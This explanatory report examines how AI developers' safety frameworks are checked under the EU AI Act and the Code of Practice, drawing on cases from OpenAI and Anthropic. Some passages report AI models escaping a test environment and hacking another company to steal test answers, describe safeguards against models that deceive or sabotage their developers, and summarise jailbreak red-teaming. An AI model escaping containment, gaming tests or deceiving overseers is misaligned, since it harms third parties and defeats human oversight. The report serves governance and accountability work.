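# Internal and independent assessment of whether AI developers follow their safety and security frameworks

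## Safety and security frameworks and the rules that call for them

A safety and security framework is an AI developer's written policy for finding, measuring and limiting the severe, large-scale risks of its most capable models. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into the computers that run a power grid. The developer writes the framework itself and carries out most of it in private, so people outside the company cannot normally see whether staff ran a test when they were supposed to, or where they stored a copy of the model.

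Adherence means that a company does what it wrote in its framework, and adequacy means that doing so would be enough for the risks. Both now have some legal weight. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary companion to the Act, turns those duties into detailed rules about frameworks. Several US states have also passed laws.

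### What goes into a framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what a framework must contain if a developer signs the Code. Most of the required content depends on risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. For biological risk, a low tier might cover models that add little to what a search engine offers, and a high tier might cover models that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates, as long as it explains its assumptions.

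The developer has to test a model to know which tier it belongs in, and the timing of the tests matters because a model's abilities grow during training. The developer runs light tests, which may be automatic, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in the framework, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a widening of the group of people with access. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks the model could pose, analyses each of them (with tests, scenarios and an estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must do all this at least once before release, and again when something undermines the earlier reasoning, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable.

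The framework also outlines the safeguards required at each tier. Some limit what the model does or who can use it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers, training the model to refuse, and giving early access only to vetted users. Others protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders.

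A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and people find ways around safeguards. If the risks are too high, the signatory must take steps such as holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess it again. Each signatory sets its own standard for "acceptable" but must justify it.

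A framework can also include a "marginal-risk" clause, an exception to this rule for when a company considers going ahead because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's supervisors told signatories such clauses are for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. A company that invokes its clause may release a model it would otherwise have held back and still adhere to its framework.

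Finally, the framework has to show who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with four responsibilities that a company must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that counts as meeting the requirement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in a larger company |
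|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance to the board that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

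The arrangement separates the people who build models from the people who oversee the risks. It leaves the company to decide who signs off a release, and the company has to explain to the EU's supervisors how it reached each decision.

### The models that the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for a small group of the most capable ones, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

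A model enters this class if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

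Training computation is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer can predict it before training starts, which is much harder to do with capabilities, but a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, though it has not yet done so. A provider (the EU's word for the developer that places a model on the market) can contest the presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk.

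Providers of models in this class have four extra duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces from the Act. They must:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

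The Code organises the duties in Article 55 around a framework, a word the article itself does not use. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The Code and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with companies and other interested parties. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final safety and security chapter has ten. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models and have little to do with frameworks.

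Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code, and this is most of the reason to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement for providers that adhere to the Code on checking that adherence, while a provider that does not sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that never signed it. However, Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

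In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. The list does not show which chapters each of the 21 signed, and a provider with no systemic-risk models may leave out the safety chapter, so probably fewer than 22 companies have taken on that chapter's commitments.

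### The AI Office and the Model Report

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a copy of the Commission's press release. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

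The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

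For any single model, the central document is the Model Report. A framework covers a company's models in general; a Model Report covers one model (or a few closely related ones) and explains why the provider thought it safe enough to release. Under the Code it contains:

- a description of the model, how the provider made it and how the provider intends it to behave;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
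- all test results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- an account of how the provider took the decision to go ahead;
- any available reports from outside testers, or the reasons for having used none.

The conditions in the second item are especially useful to someone checking on the provider later, because the provider has committed in advance to a list of events that should make it reconsider.

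The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers the provider to be acting in good faith and gets an interim version without delay. The provider must update the report when there is good reason to think the justification has weakened. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The AI Office sees the whole document apart from anything that national security law requires the provider to black out. The provider has to publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

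Providers write these reports about themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and test results. Under the Code, the AI Office can ask for a larger number of random samples and for records of the key decisions in a provider's risk assessment, but the provider still runs most of the tests and keeps the records.

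### Three stages in a model's life

Assessors can check different things at different stages. During development, from the start of training to release, they can check whether the tests took place at the trigger points and whether the weights stayed secure. At release, they can check whether the full assessment was done before release, whether the safeguards met the conditions for the model's tier and whether the right people approved the release. After release, they can check whether the safeguards still work against new attacks and whether the company reassessed the model when incidents or new abilities gave it reason to.

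The line between development and release is not clear-cut. Companies keep training models that are already on the market. Under the Code, if a provider deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires a new Model Report, it must finish the report and the full assessment behind it before the change reaches users. It is also unclear how early the obligations begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that arise from development, and signatories of the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life.

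### An invented framework

Real frameworks run to many pages, and a short example makes the different kinds of check easier to compare. The following framework is invented, as is the developer that wrote it. It has four rules:

1. The developer repeats its dangerous-capability tests whenever training compute has grown fourfold since the last round.
2. The developer releases a model in the biological-risk tier only if the model's filters block at least 95% of a set of attack prompts.
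3. The developer keeps model weights on registered machines only.
4. A committee of the board approves each release after reading the Model Report.

Rule 1 sets a trigger point. If the last round of tests took place at 10^24 training operations, the next is due at 4 × 10^24 and the one after that at 1.6 × 10^25, by which time the model has passed the EU's threshold. Rule 2 ties a safeguard to a tier. If testers write 1,000 attack prompts, which are requests meant to get dangerous help past the filters, the filters must stop at least 950. Rule 3 is a security measure, and the register is the developer's own list of approved computers. Rule 4 gives the release decision to a committee of the board. It is also stricter on timing than the Code, because this developer must finish the Model Report before release even where the AI Office would accept it 15 business days late.

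## Following a framework and having a good one

Whether a company follows its framework, whether the framework is good enough, and whether the company is obeying the law are separate questions. A developer could follow all four rules of the invented framework and still release a dangerous model, for instance if the people who wrote its attack prompts were less skilled than real attackers. It could also break one of the rules without harming anyone.

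### Adherence, adequacy and legal compliance

A company adheres to its framework over a period if it does everything required by the version in force at the time, whatever the outcome. A rule counts only if its conditions arise, so a developer with no model in the biological-risk tier cannot break Rule 2.

A framework is adequate if following it would keep the risks at an acceptable level, so a company can have an adequate framework and not follow it. Adequacy also depends on the models the framework covers, so a framework that was adequate last year can become inadequate even if its text has not changed.

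Legal compliance means that the company's conduct meets the duties that the law places on it.

The Code distinguishes a framework's adequacy from a company's adherence to it, and Measure 1.3 of the final text (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to assess both at intervals. The adequacy assessment covers whether the framework's processes and measures suit the systemic risks from the company's models, given how the company develops and releases them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. The adherence assessment covers any lapses since the last assessment, the reasons for them, and whatever the company must now put in place to keep adhering. If further lapses are a risk, the company must plan how to prevent them.

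*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for checks by outsiders. A compliance review establishes whether a company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework and its implementation are enough for the risks. This definition of adequacy is slightly wider than the Code's because it includes implementation. If a framework calls for "expert testing" and the company hires mediocre experts, the company has arguably followed the text, but there is still an adequacy problem under this definition.

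Adherence and adequacy also require different evidence. A reviewer checks adherence to Rule 3 by comparing the developer's records of where the weights were with its register of machines. Checking whether Rule 3 is adequate requires estimating whether a thief could get the weights off a registered machine, and how much harm would follow. Two competent reviewers with the same records should agree about adherence but could easily disagree about adequacy, because it depends on forecasts and on how much risk is tolerable.

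Following a framework, or having a good one, is not the same as complying with the law. Article 55 of the AI Act applies whatever a framework contains, so a provider can follow a weak framework and still break the Act, or fall short of a framework that goes beyond the Act's requirements and still comply with it. In the second case, a signatory would still depart from the Code, because Measure 1.2 commits signatories to carry out what their frameworks describe. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so failing to do what the framework promises can itself be illegal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind that law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

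A company may also have more than one document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy on severe risks. In May 2026 it also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, and as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control as a risk in its own right, whereas the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and puts a model's ability to act or copy itself autonomously in a lower "research" class. Anyone alleging a breach therefore has to specify the document, because OpenAI could break a rule in the Preparedness Framework without departing from the Frontier Governance Framework.

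### Five hard cases

Suppose the invented developer's filters stop 930 of the 1,000 attack prompts, or 93%, which is short of the 95% in Rule 2. A week before release, the board lowers the figure to 90%, and the model is released on schedule. The developer has adhered to its framework as long as the board followed the framework's procedure for amendments, but the framework is probably now inadequate. The old rule allowed at most 50 attacks in 1,000 to get through and the new one allows up to 100, so if the developer had good reasons for 95%, it needs new evidence to justify 90%. If the board had instead changed the figure a day after release, the developer would have broken Rule 2.

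The Code makes a late change like this harder. A signatory has to record how and why it changed its framework, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. The updated framework must still be at least state-of-the-art. Signatories must also have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The Code does not specify whether this deadline also covers amendments. If it does, the developer in this example has missed it.

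In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reporter for Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at any time. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. This procedure slows down a hasty change but does not prevent the board from making one.

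A reviewer also has to judge a developer's conduct by the version of the framework in force at the time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. That policy dates from September 2023, and by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Someone who judges the company's 2026 conduct by the 2023 text may have a fair complaint about a withdrawn promise, but has not shown that the company broke the policy in force.

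If Rule 2 were instead "the developer applies appropriate safeguards before release", it would be hard to see what would break it, short of applying no safeguards at all. Such a rule is inadequate because a company could follow it and still release almost anything. For most conduct, there is also no answer to whether the company followed it. Real frameworks contain similar wording. OpenAI's requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether they do. Under the framework, staff set a measurable target for each safeguard, but they choose the targets case by case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

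A company can also follow a precise rule exactly and still use a weak test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes hiring testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The testers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete ones. OpenAI noted anecdotally that the more skilled groups succeeded in less time, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

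If the invented developer hired only people from the weaker groups, it could truthfully report that its filters had passed Rule 2. The testing would be inadequate, but the developer would still have adhered to the rule, which does not specify who writes the prompts. If the framework promises strong tests elsewhere, the developer would also have failed to adhere to it. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to capability tests meant to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, so a half-hearted test would break that commitment even if it took place on time. A signatory of the Code has less room to rely on literal wording, because the Code's measures are to be read in light of their purpose and Article 55 calls for state-of-the-art testing in any case.

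In the next case, an engineer copies the weights to an unregistered laptop on Friday and deletes them on Monday, and nobody else touches the machine. This is non-adherence to Rule 3 even though it caused no harm. If the chance of theft over the weekend was one in 1,000, nothing would be stolen 999 times out of 1,000, whether or not the risk was worth taking. Measure 1.3 of the Code makes no exception for harmless lapses, and it lists near misses among the possible reasons for a new assessment.

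A pattern of such lapses might reveal a lot about whether the framework is adequate, though a single one reveals little. If engineers keep using unregistered laptops because registering one takes three weeks, the developer has a badly designed rule as well as a discipline problem.

The last case is a marginal-risk clause, such as the one in OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the short version, in which OpenAI wrote that it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is narrower because it requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

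Using the clause counts as following the framework only if OpenAI meets all of these conditions, so lowering the safeguards quietly would be a breach. People disagree about whether the clause is adequate. Supporters argue that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, holding back one more model prevents little additional harm. Critics argue that the least careful company ends up setting the standard. If a rival's filters stop 80% of attacks, the requirement to stay more protective would let OpenAI go from 95% down to 81%. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. On balance the clause looks like a weak point in the framework's adequacy, though the duty to announce its use at least lets outsiders object.

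### Departures that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has published a list of its own departures from an earlier version of its policy. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues clauses from companies' documents, reproduces the passage. After reviewing its adherence, Anthropic identified "a small number of instances" in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval had run out.
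- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned, meaning a margin between the level at which the tests raise the alarm and the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

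The late tests were clearly non-adherence, but probably trivial, since three days is a small part of three months. The weak techniques matter more. A model that gets one attempt and no room to reason may look less capable than it is, and the company could then place it in too low a tier and apply too few safeguards. The missing buffer has a similar effect, because without a margin the warning may come too late. Both are real examples of the weak test. Anthropic counted them as shortfalls against its own policy, so they were non-adherence as well as poor testing.

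The company compiled this list about itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete. But the company admitted to being three days late, so it evidently checked its records in some detail.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI treated at launch as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the level as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

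The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then skipped a safeguard its framework required against misaligned models, which might deceive their developers or sabotage their work (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the framework requires this safeguard only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and that the company was confident it had complied with California's AI safety law (Nolan, 2026).

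The dispute is over one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For High cybersecurity, the column of required safeguards includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. Another table, on the research class of capabilities, gives some support to OpenAI's position. It lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that has reached High in some area.

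OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguard applied regardless of autonomy. It said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

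On the plain reading of the required column, this was non-adherence. That reading seems more natural, because a condition that limits a duty would normally appear beside the duty. If OpenAI's reading is right, adherence depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Its results were not all reassuring, since in simulated attacks on computer networks the model kept making coherent progress through many steps, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities, because it treated being unable to rule out the cybersecurity capability as enough to trigger safeguards, but the lack of a demonstration of autonomy as enough to avoid them.

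The dispute also raises the question of whether the framework was adequate, however its wording is read. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If a High-capability model used inside the company needs stronger protection than that, a framework that did not require that protection was too weak.

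Whether OpenAI broke California law is also a separate question. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Hugging Face, Astra and the duty to halt

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's higher danger level.

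A model can reach that level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and with no human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached that level, but he pointed out that the flaws they used might not cover every level of severity. That doubt affects only the first way. The second is hard to judge because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target or how new an attack has to be.

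OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level, and said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, states that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but does not name the unreleased system from the incident. The allegation about the July models is therefore unproven, and OpenAI has not publicly given a direct answer to it for the unreleased model.

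Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Now its models had reportedly operated on their own for days. But the framework's rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and these models were taking a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. If a test run is not a deployment, OpenAI may have followed the rule, but the rule would have been inadequate because it did not cover the run where things went wrong. OpenAI came close to conceding this when it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework.

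In the same 7 August post, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the hack. This raised a harder question about adherence, because at that level the framework calls on the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued some training and testing that did. It reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards desired behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and disclosed that it had restarted the large run on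 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as having committed the company to a pause at this threshold, and reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Whether the pause satisfied the framework depends on how one reads it:

| Reading of the duty to halt | Did OpenAI adhere? |
|---|---|
| All development stops as soon as the company cannot rule out Critical capability | No, because some Astra training continued after 7 August |
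| Development stops only once the company concludes that the model is Critical | Probably, if it had specified the new standards before it reached that conclusion |
| Development stops until the company has specified the new standards, even if it has not yet applied them | Unclear without the date on which it specified them |

In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High simply because it could not rule that out, which supports the strictest reading of the framework. The wording supports a looser reading, because the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using its overall judgement, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its standards. However, a separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI could not have resumed just by writing down a standard. To settle the matter, a reviewer would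 need the group's dated decisions, the dates of the new standards and a list of the Astra runs that continued.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. This is hardly non-adherence, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and not a commitment, but it left the company to work out its rules for the most dangerous models after it might already have had one.

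### Do adherence checks reward vague promises?

Anthropic had promised tests every three months, so it had to report being three days late. Had it promised tests "at regular intervals", it would have had nothing to report. This suggests a general argument against checking adherence alone:

1. An adherence check can find a failure only where the framework rules something out.
2. A vaguer framework rules out less, so a check will find fewer failures in it.
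3. Companies write their own frameworks and can amend them.
4. A finding of failure is costly to a company, and vague wording costs it less.
5. A company that faces only adherence checks therefore has a reason to write vaguely.

The first two premises are nearly true by definition. The third is true of a company acting alone, but it applies less fully to signatories of the Code, which requires their frameworks to include certain things, such as measurable risk tiers. Signatories must also assess both whether they follow their frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate.

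The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Vague wording can still get a company into trouble. In February, ambiguity did not spare OpenAI a public accusation of breaking the law. Clear promises are also useful in themselves. Homewood and colleagues argue that outside reviews can reassure governments, customers and competitors that a company is keeping its word. Such reassurance means little if the company's promises are too vague to test. Still, the premise probably holds where breaking a framework carries legal penalties. Johnston described California's law as setting a low floor, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer a plan that is hard to break. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices California still faces in putting its law into practice.

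A reviewer can report that a rule is too vague to check. Suppose two companies have 20 rules each. The first has followed 12, and the other eight are too vague to judge. The second has followed 18 and broken two. If the reviewer reports only breaches, the first company looks better because it has none. If the reviewer also reports the uncheckable rules, readers learn that the first company has made eight promises that nobody can hold it to. To show that a rule is uncheckable, the reviewer only has to show that two people with full access to the records could not agree on what would count as breaking it. This does not require a view on how much risk is acceptable.

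This weakens the incentive to be vague without removing it. The finding only has an effect if it reaches someone who cares about it, and the first company would still fare better under a law that punishes only violations. Some rules also have to leave room for judgement, because nobody can list in advance every sign that a model has become dangerous. In those cases the framework can at least specify who decides, by when, and what reasons they must put in writing, so that a reviewer can check the procedure even where the judgement is open to argument. OpenAI's framework partly does this by committing the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning.

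The reply also doesn't address rules that are clear but weak. If Rule 2 required the filters to block at least 5% of attack prompts, any reviewer could check compliance and almost any developer could pass. A reviewer would find fault with the rule only by assessing whether it was adequate.

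## The developer's own check of its adherence

The staff of an AI company can see its training logs, test results and board minutes, so they are best placed to notice that it has broken its own framework. Signatories of the Code must use that access to check whether they are following their frameworks. The drafters rewrote this duty in every version between November 2024 and July 2025, and at one point removed most of it.

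### The duty in the four texts

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed in a two-line Measure 16 that signatories assess every year whether their framework was adequate and whether they were following it, and present the result to their board. The draft left open which questions the assessment should answer and how to define adequacy.

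A month later, the same group supplied the questions in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under Commitment 15, a signatory would check its adherence six months after releasing a model and give evidence for its answers to these questions:

- Did the model adhere to the framework? (In practice, this means whether the company followed the framework when it made and released the model.)
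- Did the Model Reports follow the framework, and did they contain enough evidence to judge compliance with it?
- Had the company carried out the safeguards and assessments that the Model Report promised for the period after release?
- Did the Model Reports document any risks that the framework had not identified?

Nobody can answer the third question on release day, which may be why the drafters chose to wait six months.

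The second draft also listed possible indicators of success. One was that the company carried out the assessments every six months, although the commitment itself mentioned only one adherence check per model. Others were that the company dealt with any concerns before release or the next assessment, that its own assessment was positive, that an external auditor's was too, and that its framework was as rigorous as those of companies with similar risks. Counting a positive result as success is a mistake when a company assesses itself, because employees who find a breach make their employer look worse. A much better measure is whether the company fixed what it found.

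The drafters' notes in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* record a widespread concern, especially among providers, that the assessments would create too much paperwork relative to the reduction in risk. The strongest objections were to the adherence check and the frequency of the assessments. Objectors wanted material changes, rather than a fixed schedule, to trigger assessments.

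The drafters removed the adherence assessment, so Commitment II.9 of the third draft covered only adequacy. Two parts of the old duty remained. A provider that updated a Model Report had to assess whether it had followed its framework for that model since the previous report. Providers also had to consider, in their yearly adequacy assessments, whether there was strong reason to believe that they would follow their frameworks over the next 12 months. Because this second assessment was a forecast, a provider could answer yes in good faith even if its logs contained a breach that nobody had looked for.

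Samwald and colleagues restored the check on past conduct in the final Code. Measure 1.3 requires it every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence, or the adequacy of its framework, has been or will be materially undermined. This looks like a compromise, since the check stayed but companies got a longer interval and a trigger based on material changes. The company must record each instance of non-adherence and the reasons for it, and plan a remedy where there is a risk of further lapses.

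For a model released on 1 March 2026, the four texts give these deadlines:

| Text | When the company must check its adherence | Deadline for this model |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Once a year, with no starting date | Depends on the company's yearly cycle; 1 March 2027 if the cycle starts at release |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Six months after release | 1 September 2026 |
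| Third draft, March 2025 | At each update of the Model Report, plus a yearly forecast | No fixed date for past conduct; forecast by 1 March 2027 if this is the company's first model in the class |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Every 12 months from release, or sooner on reasonable grounds | 1 March 2027 |

The last deadline could arrive earlier. Under Measure 1.3, the 12 months run from the release of a model, but the assessment concerns the framework, which covers all of a company's models. If the company had released another model on 1 September 2025, the assessment due a year later would also cover how it handled the March model. A company with only one model can wait the full 12 months.

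### Breaches during development

With a late start, a lapse can go unchecked for more than a year. Suppose the invented developer from earlier tested its model at 2 × 10^25 training operations. Rule 1 requires new tests whenever training computation has grown fourfold, so the next round was due at 8 × 10^25. Training passed that point on 15 November 2025, but the developer did not run the tests until 24 November, at 1 × 10^26. It released the model on 1 March 2026. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to check its adherence by 1 September 2026, nine and a half months after the lapse. The final Code gives it until 1 March 2027, fifteen and a half months after the lapse.

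By then it is too late for the most useful response. Rule 1 exists so that the developer learns of a dangerous ability while it can still pause training or tighten security. For nine days, this developer trained a model without knowing whether the model needed stronger protection. If someone had stolen the weights during that time, no later plan could have recovered them.

The fault may also have spread to other models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A single company that kept up this pace would release three more models before its first yearly assessment, and might test all of them on the same faulty schedule.

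The duty to assess sooner when there are reasonable grounds helps only if someone has already noticed the problem. The developer also decides whether a nine-day delay is "material", and could plausibly conclude that it is not.

It is also slightly unclear how far back the first assessment has to go, because Measure 1.3 covers non-adherence since the last assessment and there is no earlier one. The sensible reading is that the first assessment covers everything since the company adopted its framework, including development. Otherwise, a company could break its rules throughout training and never have to record it.

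The Code would allow a company to check before each release whether staff kept to the testing schedule, and to give the result to whoever approves the release. For Rule 1, this only involves comparing a training log with the dates of the tests. One reason to wait until after release is that the developer already has to complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report before or around that time, and another document might be the kind of paperwork that providers complained about. But the risk assessment is about how dangerous the model is, and a company can complete it without checking whether staff kept to the schedule.

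### Who carries out the check

Measure 1.3 does not specify who carries out the assessment or who receives it. Under the first two drafts, the board received it, and the second draft allowed either the company's own staff or outsiders to carry it out. In the final Code, the closest guidance is Measure 8.1, which sets out the four responsibilities described earlier, from oversight to assurance.

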